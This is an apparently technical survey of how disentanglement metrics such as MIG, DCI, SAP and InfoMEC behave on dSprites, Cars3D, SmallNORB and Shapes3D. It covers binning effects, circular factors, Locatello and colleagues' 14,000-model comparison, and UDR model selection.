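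Do and Tran object that dividing by entropy favours factors with low entropy. They treat it as optional in their own version of MIG, called RMIG. Carbonneau and colleagues describe another alternative, DCIMIG, which adds up the gaps first and divides by the total entropy of all the factors. It measures gaps dimension by dimension, but for the invented representation those gaps have the same size. They come to 12.6 bits out of dSprites' 19.5, which gives a score of 0.65. A representation that stored shape, scale and orientation instead would get 0.49, while its MIG would still be 0.60. (This ignores the symmetries that make some orientations impossible to see.)

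Weighting by entropy also has a drawback, because the entropies depend on the grid the designers chose. If they had used 64 positions per axis instead of 32, each position factor would have 6 bits of entropy, and the invented representation's DCIMIG would rise from 0.65 to 0.68, while its MIG would stay at 0.60. Dividing by total entropy also means that a model could ignore shape and lose only 8% of the score, although shape is probably the first thing a person would mention about the picture. Equal weights seem the better default for dSprites, as long as readers know the weights are a convention.

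Whatever the weights, an average conceals which factors a model has missed. Do and Tran published RMIG factor by factor for models trained on dSprites, dividing by entropy:

| Model | Shape | Scale | Orientation | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| β-VAE | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

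The FactorVAE shows a less clear-cut version of the invented representation's pattern, scoring well on scale and both positions, poorly on shape, and close to zero on orientation. A model that had half-learned every factor could have the same average of 0.49. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting every factor separately for this reason. Low scores on a few factors may indicate a problem with the data or the choice of factors, whereas mediocre scores on all of them indicate a problem with the model.

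### Twenty bins

The calculations so far treat mutual information as known exactly. In practice, a latent dimension can take any value, and most programs estimate its mutual information with a factor by dividing the dimension's range into bins and counting images. Locatello and colleagues use 20 bins.

A dimension with 20 bins can carry at most ln 20, or 3.00 nats, of information about a factor. That is more than enough for shape and scale, but too little for position and orientation. However good the model is, a dimension can score at most ln 20/ln 32 = 0.86 for a position factor and ln 20/ln 40 = 0.81 for orientation.

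With equal-width bins, the invented representation scores slightly below the maximum for position. Its 32 evenly spaced values fall into 20 bins, so 12 bins hold two values each and 8 hold one. The bin number then carries 4.25 of the 5 bits, a fraction of 0.85. The MIG becomes (0 + 1 + 0 + 0.85 + 0.85)/5, or 0.54.

Binning the labels as well removes this loss and returns the MIG to 0.60. Neighbouring positions then merge in the labels exactly as they do in the latent dimension, so the label's bin and the latent dimension's bin determine each other. However, the test no longer checks fine detail, so a model that could not tell neighbouring positions apart would score just as high.

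| | No bins | 20 bins for latent dimensions | 20 bins for latent dimensions and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each position | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Shape and orientation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIG | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Published descriptions make it hard to tell whether the field's standard code, disentanglement_lib, bins the factor labels as well as the latent dimensions. Locatello and colleagues, who released the library with their study, bin the latent dimensions and then write that they compute a factor's entropy "using again 20 bins", which suggests that they bin the labels too. Carbonneau and colleagues give a formula for the library with bins for both, but the formula also works if each label value is its own bin.

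The library most likely bins only the latent dimensions. A user's contribution to GitHub's *Computing MIG and AAM for other datasets* contains a MIG routine with the same function names as disentanglement_lib. It cuts the codes into 20 bins but takes both the mutual information and the entropy from the original labels. dSprites labels are already whole-number classes, so a program has no need to bin them. If the library works this way, the ceilings of 0.86 and 0.81 apply to its published scores. (The posted routine is not safe to copy. It draws each histogram across the latent dimensions of one image, when it should draw it across all images for one dimension.)

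Other public code bins both the latent dimensions and the factors. *metrics.py*, a collection of disentanglement scores on GitHub, builds a 20-by-20 table for each pair of latent dimension and factor, and computes the factor's entropy from the same 20 bins. According to a comment in the file, MIG is not strictly defined for continuous factors. Two programs that both report "MIG with 20 bins" can therefore give the invented representation 0.54 and 0.60, a difference large enough to be mistaken for an improvement.

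The range of the bins matters as well as their number. The routine on GitHub spreads its bins from a dimension's lowest value to its highest. Do and Tran always use −4 to 4, where most latent values fall. A dimension with a variance of 1 and evenly spread values runs only from about −1.7 to 1.7, so with 20 bins over the fixed range it would occupy about nine, and its ceiling for position would be about ln 9/ln 32, or 0.63.

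Do and Tran tested how the number of bins affects RMIG on dSprites. With few bins, RMIG was low because the coarse binning made the two most informative dimensions hard to tell apart. It rose as they added bins and levelled off above 200. The models ranked in the same order throughout, so they conclude that RMIG can rank models as long as everyone uses the same number of bins. This supports comparisons within one study, but not between papers that used different settings.

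Their other score, JEMMIG, keeps rising as the bins get finer, and a lower score is better. It adds a penalty to the MIG idea for anything a dimension contains beyond its factor, and finer bins reveal more detail in the dimension, all of which adds to the penalty. Factor size also matters. Their FactorVAE had nearly the same RMIG for scale and horizontal position, but its normalised JEMMIG was worse for scale, at 0.34 against 0.29. Do and Tran explain that a dimension cut into 100 bins matches a factor with 32 values better than one with 6.

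### What bins do to curved and noisy codes

The invented representation has evenly spaced values and no noise. Carbonneau and colleagues tested what happens without these advantages. They constructed the codes directly instead of training models on images, so they knew exactly how good each code was.

In one experiment, each factor had its own latent dimension, which always rose when the factor rose, so a perfect score was correct. The researchers then changed the relationship between factor and dimension from a nearly straight line to a tangent curve, flat in the middle and steep at both ends. Scores that rely on a straight-line fit, such as SAP, fell as expected. Scores based on mutual information also fell, although mutual information itself doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

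The equal-width bins caused this second fall. By the formula in the experiment, the most extreme curve puts about 97% of the samples in the two middle bins out of ten. The bin number then reveals little more than whether the factor is in the upper or lower half of its range, which is about 1 bit out of 3.3. A flawless dimension would get roughly a third of the MIG it should. Bins that hold equal numbers of samples would avoid the problem, since the curve doesn't change the order of the values.

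A second experiment kept the relationship linear and added random noise. Each dimension still encoded only one factor, so the code was as disentangled as before, but the noise pushed values into neighbouring bins and the scores based on mutual information dropped quickly. DCI dropped much less, because a good predictor learns to ignore noise. Part of that robustness was misleading, since a code of pure noise still scored more than 0.3 on DCI when the predictor was a penalised linear model.

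Scores computed by holding one factor fixed depend on bins in another way when that factor is continuous, because no two images share exactly the same value. Wide bins let the factor vary within a batch, while narrow bins may contain too few images to fill one. dSprites avoids this problem because even its most finely divided factor has 18,432 images per value. For other data, Carbonneau and colleagues knew of no procedure for finding the right bin width for any type of score.

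They consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, partly because it needs no bins. However, it took by far the most computation of all the scores they implemented, and a badly tuned forest distorts the result.

Binning is less reliable when there is little data. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that with few samples and many narrow bins, a strong relationship can look weak, because a noisy value rarely lands in exactly the right bin. Binning can also make an unrelated dimension look informative. If every image has its own bin, the bin number identifies the image and therefore determines all of its labels, so a dimension of pure noise would appear to predict every factor perfectly.

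### Guessing, classes and circles

Some scores depend on a trained classifier, which is sometimes right by chance. Guessing scores 1/5 on the FactorVAE metric, or 1/4 if the two position factors are merged. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest rescaling the result so that guessing scores 0, which changes the invented representation's 0.60 to 0.50.

When a classifier predicts the value of a factor instead, its chance accuracy is 33% for shape, 17% for scale, 3.1% for a position and 2.5% for orientation. This affects the gap in SAP, because a second-best dimension with no information about the factor still reaches chance accuracy. A dimension that identifies its factor perfectly can therefore score at most 0.67 for shape but 0.975 for orientation.

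The explicitness score of Ridgeway and Mozer avoids this because guessing scores 0.5 for every class, but unlike MIG, it gives factors unequal weight. As Carbonneau and colleagues describe it, the score averages over all classes of all factors. On dSprites that makes 113 classifiers, 40 for orientation and 3 for shape, so orientation would count more than thirteen times as much as shape.

The score can also depend on whether a program treats a factor as a quantity or a set of classes. With SAP's original straight-line fit for quantities, the invented representation's position dimensions get a perfect $R^2$ of 1. Locatello and colleagues instead compute SAP with a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that treats the 32 positions as unrelated classes. The common form of this classifier trains one yes-or-no rule per class. With a single latent dimension as input, each rule is one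 cut along a line. A cut can separate the leftmost position from all the others, but not the seventeenth, which has other positions on both sides. A dimension that encodes position perfectly can therefore get a low accuracy, which shrinks the SAP gap.

Whether the SAP code treats a factor as categorical can depend on how its labels are stored. The *metrics.py* file on GitHub treats a factor as categorical if it has at most ten values and they are all whole numbers. dSprites stores scale both as class numbers and as sizes from 0.5 to 1, so the code trains a classifier if it is given the class numbers and fits a line if it is given the sizes.

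For DCI with decision trees, the order of the values matters less, because a tree can make several cuts along one dimension. But DCI's prediction error depends on whether the program treats orientation as 40 classes or as a quantity. With classes, predicting 18° for an object turned by 9° counts as just as wrong as predicting 180°. If orientation is a quantity, the jump from 360° back to 0° distorts the error.

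Missing factors cause another problem for DCI. Tree software such as scikit-learn scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, however badly the trees predict it. In the invented representation, trees predicting shape from position and scale can only fit chance patterns, but their importances still add up to 1. If the trees for shape and orientation each spread this total evenly over the three dimensions, each dimension has an importance of 1 for its own factor and 1/3 for each of the two missing ones. The proportions are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and DCI disentanglement is 0.41. Modularity and InfoM, calculated exactly, are both 1 for the same representation. All three scores are meant to measure whether dimensions mix factors, and none do here, so the correct score is 1.

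Circular factors cause trouble for SAP even when the program treats them as quantities. Carbonneau and colleagues constructed a code that stored each of four angles as a cosine and a sine. Its MIG was 0, because both dimensions carry the same amount of information about the angle, but its SAP was 0.6. That is close to the gap in a straight-line fit, where the sine explains 0.61 of the variance in the angle and the cosine explains none. A code that stored each angle twice got a SAP of 0.

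The score of 0.6 depends on where the angle starts. If the designers had put the zero mark 45° further round the circle, the sine and the cosine would each explain about 0.30 of the label's variance, and the same code for the same pictures would score 0 instead of 0.61.

### One β-VAE, scored whole and in pairs

Gupta and colleagues' August 2026 study of a method called FactoMap includes the most direct test of what an average can hide. They trained β-VAEs with ten latent dimensions on all of dSprites, tried seven values of β from 0.1 to 20, and chose β = 10 based on its results on InfoMEC, a three-part score from Hsu and colleagues. They then rescored the same trained model on subsets in which only two of the five factors varied.

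Their version of InfoMEC estimates mutual information from bins, for the labels as well as the latent dimensions. InfoE needs no bins.

| Factors that vary | Images available | InfoM, 10 bins | InfoM, 50 bins | InfoC, 10 bins | InfoE (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 737,280 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Both positions | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Scale and orientation | 240 | 0.84 | 0.50 | undefined | 0.51 |
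| Orientation and shape | 120 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Scale and shape | 18 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

On the full dataset, the same model's InfoM fell from 0.82 to 0.71 as the number of bins rose from 10 to 50. The invented representation would have an InfoM of 1 with either number of bins, so the fall comes from the model's imperfections. One possible reason is that 10 bins merge the 32 positions into 10 groups, and a dimension that only roughly tracks position scores higher on groups than on exact values.

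The number of bins also changed which β scored highest. By InfoM alone, β = 20 was best with 10 bins, β = 10 with 20 bins, and β = 20 again with 50. The top scores were nearly tied, so this doesn't contradict the stable rankings that Do and Tran found, but it shows that the number of bins can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

The clearest result is that no latent dimension encoded orientation when only scale and orientation varied. Only one dimension was active, and it encoded scale. InfoC is undefined here because its formula divides by zero when only one dimension is active. The InfoE of 0.51 fits this result because it is almost exactly the average of 1 for a factor the model captured completely and 0 for one it lost. On the full dataset, the InfoE of 0.59 is close to the 0.60 that the invented representation would get for capturing three of five factors perfectly, although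 other combinations could produce the same average.

Despite the loss, InfoM and InfoC on the full dataset were both above 0.8. Gupta and colleagues explain that the model separated the two position factors well, which raised the average. InfoM also cannot detect a missing factor, and its value doesn't change when all of a dimension's information is multiplied by a constant.

The drops in InfoM on the pairs are weaker evidence, partly because two-factor and five-factor scores are on different scales. InfoM's rescaling assigns 0 to an even split, where the largest share is 1/5 with five factors and 1/2 with two. A dimension whose largest share is 0.8 therefore scores 0.75 in a five-factor test and 0.60 in a two-factor test.

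This explains most of the fall for the two positions. Gupta and colleagues write that this pair did not score lower than the full dataset, but their tables show 0.82 for the full dataset and 0.67 for the pair with 10 bins. But before rescaling, the average largest share is 0.86 for the full dataset and 0.83 for the pair, so the model separates the positions about as well as the overall figure suggests.

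The other pairs have too few images. Gupta and colleagues warn that the mutual information estimates on the small subsets are too high, and they treat the results for pairs as only qualitative. Latent dimensions that were inactive on the full dataset, where they accounted for at most 20% of any factor's entropy, appeared to account for up to 96% of the entropy of scale on a subset.

For scale and shape, having so few images could explain the low InfoM almost by itself. With 50 bins and only 18 images, most images are alone in their bin, so the bin number determines both scale and shape. Each dimension then seems fully and equally informative about both factors, and InfoM drops to nearly 0. The 0.02 is therefore not evidence that the model confuses scale with shape. The near-perfect InfoE for this pair also means little, because a linear predictor with several inputs can easily fit 18 images.

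Gupta and colleagues link the trouble with orientation to the symmetries of the square and the ellipse, but they did not test this explanation. They could have tested it by training the same model only on hearts, which lack these symmetries.

### FactoShapes, with no grid

A grid dataset contains few images that differ in only two factors, so Gupta and colleagues made FactoShapes, a dataset without a grid. Each image shows a coloured object on a black background and has four factors: hue, scale, horizontal position and vertical position. In the continuous mode, a program draws each factor from its whole range and can generate any number of images. For their experiments, they fixed the position and generated 100,000 images that differed only in hue and scale. Shapes3D, which also varies hue and scale, has only 80 such images for any fixed setting of its other factors.

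Hue is circular, like orientation, but every hue looks different, so no symmetry complicates the results. Hue also interacts with scale. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so its effect on the image, measured as a distance between pixel values, grows in proportion to the object's width. Changing the scale alters only a thin band at the edge, so its effect grows with the square root of the width. The largest objects in FactoShapes are twice as wide as the smallest, so the effect of hue relative to scale grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, across the range. Gupta and colleagues measured these effects on the rendered images and found growth rates close to those predicted. Although the program draws hue and scale independently, no fixed choice of units makes equal steps in both change the image equally at every object size.

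FactoMap builds this geometry into the representation:

1. The researchers choose a lattice, here 40 sites by 20, and decide whether its edges join up. Each site holds a prototype, which is an image that training can change.
2. For each training image, the program finds the most similar prototype, pixel by pixel.
3. It moves that prototype towards the image, and also moves the prototypes at nearby sites, by less the further away they are. This neighbourhood shrinks during training.
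4. After training, an image's code is the row and column of its closest prototype.

Neighbouring sites therefore end up with similar pictures. Gupta and colleagues compared a flat grid, a cylinder that closes one direction into a circle, and a cone whose circle grows with the size of the object. The cone gave substantially better InfoMEC scores than the other two. On the flat grid, neither hue nor scale lined up with the rows or columns. The cylinder correctly includes a circle, but the circle has the same length at every scale, and the cylinder did not separate the factors well either.

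A β-VAE trained on the same images had a nearly perfect InfoM score of about 0.98 with 10 bins for every β from 0.3 to 15, but no traversal of the latent dimension most informative about hue covered the full hue circle. The traversals ran from green and cyan at one end to red and magenta at the other, passing through either yellow and orange or blue and purple, depending on the starting image. A single number that varies smoothly around a circle must take each intermediate value at least twice, so it can't identify every hue.

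The β-VAE had spread hue over two dimensions, one capturing 0.67 of its entropy and the other 0.58. InfoC penalises this split and stayed near 0.6 for all of those β values, while InfoM doesn't penalise it because both dimensions encode only hue. FactoMap's best coordinate captured 0.89 of hue's entropy, but the β-VAE did better on scale, at 0.87 to FactoMap's 0.78.

InfoE also falls when a circular factor is treated as a line. For the β-VAE with β = 0.3, it was 0.95 when the predictor classified the factors and 0.79 when it fitted them as numbers. A circle stored as cosine and sine can score at most 0.61, so a perfect fit for scale would bring the average to 0.80. The β-VAE's 0.79 was close to this limit for such a code, so its shortfall from 1 comes mainly from how the label numbers the hues.

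The comparison is uneven. FactoMap trains without labels, but the researchers used the cone to specify which factor was circular and how the circle changes with scale, and they gave the β-VAE no such information. They studied FactoMap with only two varying factors, and their dSprites results come from the β-VAE alone.

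## Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D: a comparison of 14,000 models

A method that does well on flat white shapes may do badly on pictures with colour, depth and shading. Researchers usually test this next on Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, which show solid objects from several angles. In the table below, azimuth is the camera's angle around the object and elevation is the camera's angle above it.

| Dataset | Labelled factors and their sizes | Combinations | Images per combination |
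|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | car type 183, azimuth 24, elevation 4 | 17,568 | 1 |
| SmallNORB | category 5, elevation 9, azimuth 18, lighting 6 | 4,860 | 10 for each camera |
| Shapes3D | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 | 1 |

Shapes3D is the dataset most similar to dSprites. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) describes a set of computer-drawn images that covers every combination of factor values. Orientation runs only from −30° to 30°, so its label never jumps at the end of a full turn. The three hues are circular, but their labels are numbers on a line from 0 to 1, so they do jump where the hue wraps around.

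SmallNORB is older than disentanglement research. Huang and LeCun (2005), in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, photographed 50 toys for research on recognising objects by their shape, with ten toys in each of five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Disentanglement studies usually label the category but not the individual toy, so ten different pictures share each set of labels. The category provides 2.3 bits of information, and the toy's identity within the category would provide another 3.3. A model gets no credit for encoding those 3.3 bits, although two toy animals are easy to tell apart.

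### One label for 183 cars

Cars3D has a similar gap, but within a single label. The images come from Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015). Their paper, *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, trained a network to identify the change between two related images and apply it to a third. Labelling images by car and viewing angle suits that task better than it suits disentanglement, because "car type" is closer to a serial number than to a property. Two cars can differ in colour, length and body shape, but the dataset combines all three into one label with 183 possible values.

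Sources differ on the number of car models in Cars3D. galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cars3d*, which loads Reed and colleagues' original file, lists 183. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) also gives 183, with a total of 17,568 images, which equals 183 × 24 × 4. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, count 199, as does *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024). A full grid with 199 cars would need 19,104 images.

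Suppose one model uses one latent dimension each for azimuth, elevation, and the car's colour, length and body shape. If the last three are equally informative about car type, the gap for car type is 0 and the MIG is 2/3. A second model instead puts the 183 cars in an arbitrary order along a single dimension and gets a MIG of 1. With the usual 20 bins, these scores would be at most 0.65 and 0.84. MIG is therefore higher for the model that a person would find harder to interpret. SAP and DCI completeness would also penalise the first model.

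The first model gets perfect scores for DCI disentanglement and modularity because each of its dimensions is informative about only one labelled factor. A model that mixed colour with length would get the same scores, since both properties belong to car type. Separating the properties of a car can't raise any of these scores.

Trained models separate some of them. *DisDiff* (2023) reports that its model learned azimuth and car colour on Cars3D, and *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports the same for another model, EncDiff. Duan and colleagues name colour as an example of an unlabelled factor and consider the dataset a bad fit for scores that need labels. Labelling the colour of 183 cars would take little work, but the labels would still not form a full grid with length and body shape, because a collection of real car designs doesn't contain every combination.

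### Six methods, six settings, fifty seeds

By 2019, most new methods came with evidence that they beat the previous one, often on different datasets and with different networks. Locatello and colleagues set out to compare them under equal conditions. They trained over 12,000 models on seven datasets, and the 2020 extension by Locatello and colleagues added MPI3D, a set of photographs from a robotic rig. The design was:

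- Six methods. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the code can hold, and AnnealedVAE relaxes the limit during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between latent dimensions. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between them.
- Six settings per method, which vary only the strength of its penalty. For β-VAE, they were β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16.
- Fifty random seeds per setting. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights.
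- Eight datasets: dSprites, its three harder versions, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D.

This makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 8 = 14,400 models. All of them had the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions, and each was trained for 300,000 steps. The researchers fixed the settings before seeing any results. Repeating the study would take almost three years on one graphics processor.

Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the noisy codes used in training less dependent on one another, as intended. But for β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the means of those codes, which serve as the representation, became more dependent as the penalty grew. This is probably because a strong penalty leaves some dimensions almost entirely noise, and taking the mean removes that noise and exposes whatever small, correlated signal is left. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises correlations between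 the means directly.

No method won consistently. The score ranges of the six methods overlapped heavily, and a lucky seed with a bad setting often beat an unlucky seed with a good one. Locatello and colleagues found that predicting each model's score as the average for its method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Predicting from both method and setting explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed.

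The 2020 paper repeats these two percentages, but they match the original seven datasets and six metrics. Averaging its own table over all eight datasets and seven metrics gives 43% and 64%. The averages also hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and setting | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 28% | 41% | 59% |
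| Cars3D | 31% | 47% | 53% |
| Color-dSprites | 39% | 67% | 33% |
| dSprites | 41% | 65% | 35% |
| MPI3D | 51% | 73% | 27% |
| Scream-dSprites | 62% | 78% | 22% |
| SmallNORB | 68% | 85% | 15% |

Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the method. That is true of Shapes3D and Cars3D, but the SmallNORB results suggest the opposite. The percentages of variance explained also don't measure how much the scores differ. On Cars3D, method and setting together explained only 5% of the variance in the β-VAE paper's score, which could mean that nearly all the models scored about the same.

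Using the same settings for every method may have put some at a disadvantage. The study used batches of 64 images throughout, while the original work used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. It also varied no setting except the penalty strength and tried only convolutional networks. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other settings. They reply that only shared choices allow a valid comparison, and that Chen and colleagues had found that small batches did little harm to β-TCVAE. The shared settings would weaken any claim about which method is best, but Locatello and colleagues don't make one. The finding about seeds is unaffected, because those runs differed only in their seed.

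### Carrying settings from one dataset to another

Disentanglement scores require labels, so they can't guide the choice of setting on unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues first looked at quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the size of the penalty, but none reliably tracked the disentanglement scores.

The other obvious strategy is to find a good setting on a labelled dataset and reuse it. They tested this by repeating the following steps 10,000 times:

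1. Pick a seed, a metric and a dataset at random.
2. Find the method and setting with the highest score.
3. Train that choice with a new seed, possibly on another dataset, and score it, possibly with another metric. (In practice, they looked up a model they had already trained.)
4. Compare the result with that of a randomly chosen model.

The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

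| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

A useless rule would win about half the time, so little of the advantage remained when both the dataset and the metric changed. Changing only the metric reduced the advantage almost as much as changing only the dataset. The 2019 figures were similar, at 80.7% with nothing changed and 54.9% with both changed.

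Good settings carried over consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which contain the same shapes in the same positions. This is little evidence that settings would transfer to a new domain, as someone with unlabelled data would need. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) are slightly more hopeful, writing in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that transfer "may help" in choosing a setting. But even with a perfect setting, the result depends on the random seed, and they found no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

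### Two models that look alike

Most of the metrics ranked the models in similar order on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, but they agreed only mildly on Noisy-dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D. Modularity was the main outlier. IRS, a score added in 2020 that measures how far a latent dimension moves when other factors change, was also an outlier to some extent. The pairs that agreed most closely were MIG and DCI disentanglement, and the FactorVAE metric and the β-VAE score it was meant to replace.

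Even MIG and DCI disentanglement can contradict each other. Locatello and colleagues show the latent traversals of two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The first model scores twice as high as the second on MIG, but the second scores clearly higher on DCI disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues lean towards the second because one dimension of the first slightly changes shape when it shouldn't. These scores would be expected if the second model spread some factors over two dimensions each without mixing them, since MIG penalises spreading and DCI disentanglement penalises mixing.

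To separate the causes of such disagreements, they split the calculation of each score into two steps: filling in the table of factors and latent dimensions, and reducing the table to a number. When every score started from the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed strongly with one another and less with DCI disentanglement, which fits the theory because the first three all measure compactness. How the table was filled in also mattered. For the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI disentanglement, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled factors in a table built from decision trees, but orientation and wall colour did in a table of mutual information.

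Locatello and colleagues recommend using DCI's method to reduce the table to a single number, ideally for both kinds of table. Using both would reveal disagreements like this one, but would leave a researcher with two conflicting numbers.

### Learning from a hundred examples

Advocates of disentanglement had long argued that it should make later learning easier, because a classifier could find each property in its own part of the representation. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers (logistic regression) and boosted decision trees to predict the factors from each model's representation, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images.

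On the dSprites variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D, models with higher scores on most metrics also gave more accurate classifiers. The link was weaker or absent on the other datasets, including Cars3D. Its cause is unclear, because some of the metrics may partly measure how much information a representation contains, whether or not it is disentangled.

If disentanglement makes learning easier, a classifier should need fewer examples to learn from a disentangled representation. To test this, the researchers divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably correspond to a higher ratio. Shapes3D was a partial exception, because decision trees trained on few examples did better there when the model had a high MIG or DCI disentanglement score.

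Locatello and colleagues noticed that some models got a high ratio on Scream-dSprites because they were almost equally bad with 100 examples and with 10,000. The problem is worse on Cars3D, because a random sample of 100 images contains only about 77 of the 183 car types, and a classifier can't identify a type it has never seen. Even a perfect representation would therefore get at most about 42% of car types right after 100 examples, which limits its ratio to about 0.81. A representation that ignored the car type and stored only the viewing angles could get close to 1, so the negative result on Cars3D is weak evidence against disentanglement.

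Locatello and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because few of their models were well disentangled. They mention two tasks where other studies had found that disentanglement helped: reasoning about sequences of images, and preventing an unobserved sensitive property from influencing a prediction. Both tasks depend on where a representation stores its information, while predicting every factor depends mainly on whether it contains the information.

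### Choosing the models that agree

Duan and colleagues proposed the most direct method for choosing models without labels, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). Adapting Tolstoy's line about happy families, they assume that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from each other. If several training runs produce the same latent dimensions, those dimensions are probably disentangled.

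For the first half of this idea, Duan and colleagues rely on earlier theoretical work showing that VAE training leads to some ways of mixing the factors rather than others. This seems to conflict with the impossibility theorem, which allows endless equally good ways to mix them. But a VAE adds noise to each latent dimension separately, which pushes the decoder towards dimensions that change the image in unrelated ways. Runs on the same data should then find the same dimensions, apart from their order and sign. The second half rests on experience with neural networks, which, as *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) explains, usually end up with different internal representations even when trained on the same task.

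UDR works as follows:

1. Train several models that differ only in their seed.
2. For a pair of models, measure how similar each latent dimension of one is to each dimension of the other, ignoring the sign.
3. For each dimension that carries information, take its greatest similarity $r_{\max}$ and compute $r_{\max}^2/\sum r$, where the sum runs over its similarities to all dimensions of the other model.
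4. Average these values over the informative dimensions of both models.
5. Give each model the median of its results across all its pairs.

A dimension with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.81, because it has one clear partner. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.5, it contributes only 0.25.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on the dSprites and Shapes3D models that Locatello and colleagues had already trained, and on 1,800 models for Cars3D. UDR uses no labels, but its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings of four metrics that do, or 0.60 when the team compared models across settings as well as seeds. This is nearly as high as the four metrics' average correlation with one another, which was 0.67. In one test on dSprites, comparing each model with only five others gave a correlation of 0.51, and comparing it with 45 others gave 0.61.

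Two models had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDR scores (0.444 and 0.607). Duan and colleagues judged from the traversals that the model with the higher UDR score was better. They also had to judge the Cars3D models by eye, so the evidence is weakest on the dataset where a score without labels would be most useful.

The paper lists three limitations of UDR. It can't find one good model among many bad ones, because no other model would match it. It also doesn't penalise a model for missing factors, and models that learn only some of the factors often score higher. Finally, it assumes that each factor is a single quantity with a direction, which is false for hue. If two runs store hue as a pair of coordinates on a circle but start the circle at different points, their dimensions won't match one to one, even though both runs keep hue separate from everything else.

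UDR also differs in principle from label-based scores. Duan and colleagues point out that colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and that a model would get a lower label-based score for using a different system from the labels. UDR allows any set of factors, as long as the models learn the same ones. That seems right for a dataset like Cars3D with poor labels, but similarity between models shows only that the training procedure is consistent. Ten runs that all mix colour with length in the same way would still get a high UDR score.

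### A few labels, or pairs of images

Locatello and colleagues describe UDR as a way to find stable settings, but they still call choosing models without labels an unsolved problem. They encourage researchers to allow some supervision.

One option is to label a small number of images. In tests, scores computed from 100 labelled images were much less stable than scores from 10,000, but follow-up experiments showed that a small labelled set was enough to select good models. Using the same labels during training improved the models further. But those images needed labels for every factor, so this approach doesn't help if nobody knows what the factors are.

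Another option, weak supervision, is to train the model with information about how images relate to each other, but without any factor values. For example, two pictures might be marked as showing the same car from different angles. In a code that mixes car and angle, the dimensions that describe the car would change between the pictures, so training can rule that code out. Training can't do this with only separate images, which is the case the impossibility theorem covers. Video provides similar information without labeling, because most properties of a scene stay the same from one frame to the next.

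### The same datasets in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers replace the VAE's decoder with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, or with flow matching, which learns a continuous path from noise to image. They still report the FactorVAE metric and DCI disentanglement on Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a FactorVAE score 8% above the next best method on Shapes3D and MPI3D, with larger gains in DCI. The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) has the highest average DCI disentanglement on all three datasets, but its lead over earlier diffusion models is smaller than its lead over VAEs.

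*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* still follows the 2019 protocol closely. It uses the same six values of β, ten latent dimensions and 300,000 training steps, though with 10 seeds instead of 50.

Results on Cars3D are still hard to interpret because a model can appear to do well on one metric and badly on another. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* adds a preference for sparse dependencies to a FactorVAE and reports that its FactorVAE score on Cars3D rises from 0.708 to 0.752, while DCI rises from 0.135 to 0.144. Part of the difference between the metrics is the scale, since guessing among three factors already gives a FactorVAE score of 0.33. DCI also involves a harder task. The FactorVAE metric only requires detecting that the car stayed the same within a batch, while DCI requires predicting which of 183 cars it is, and the predictor may use every latent dimension to do so.

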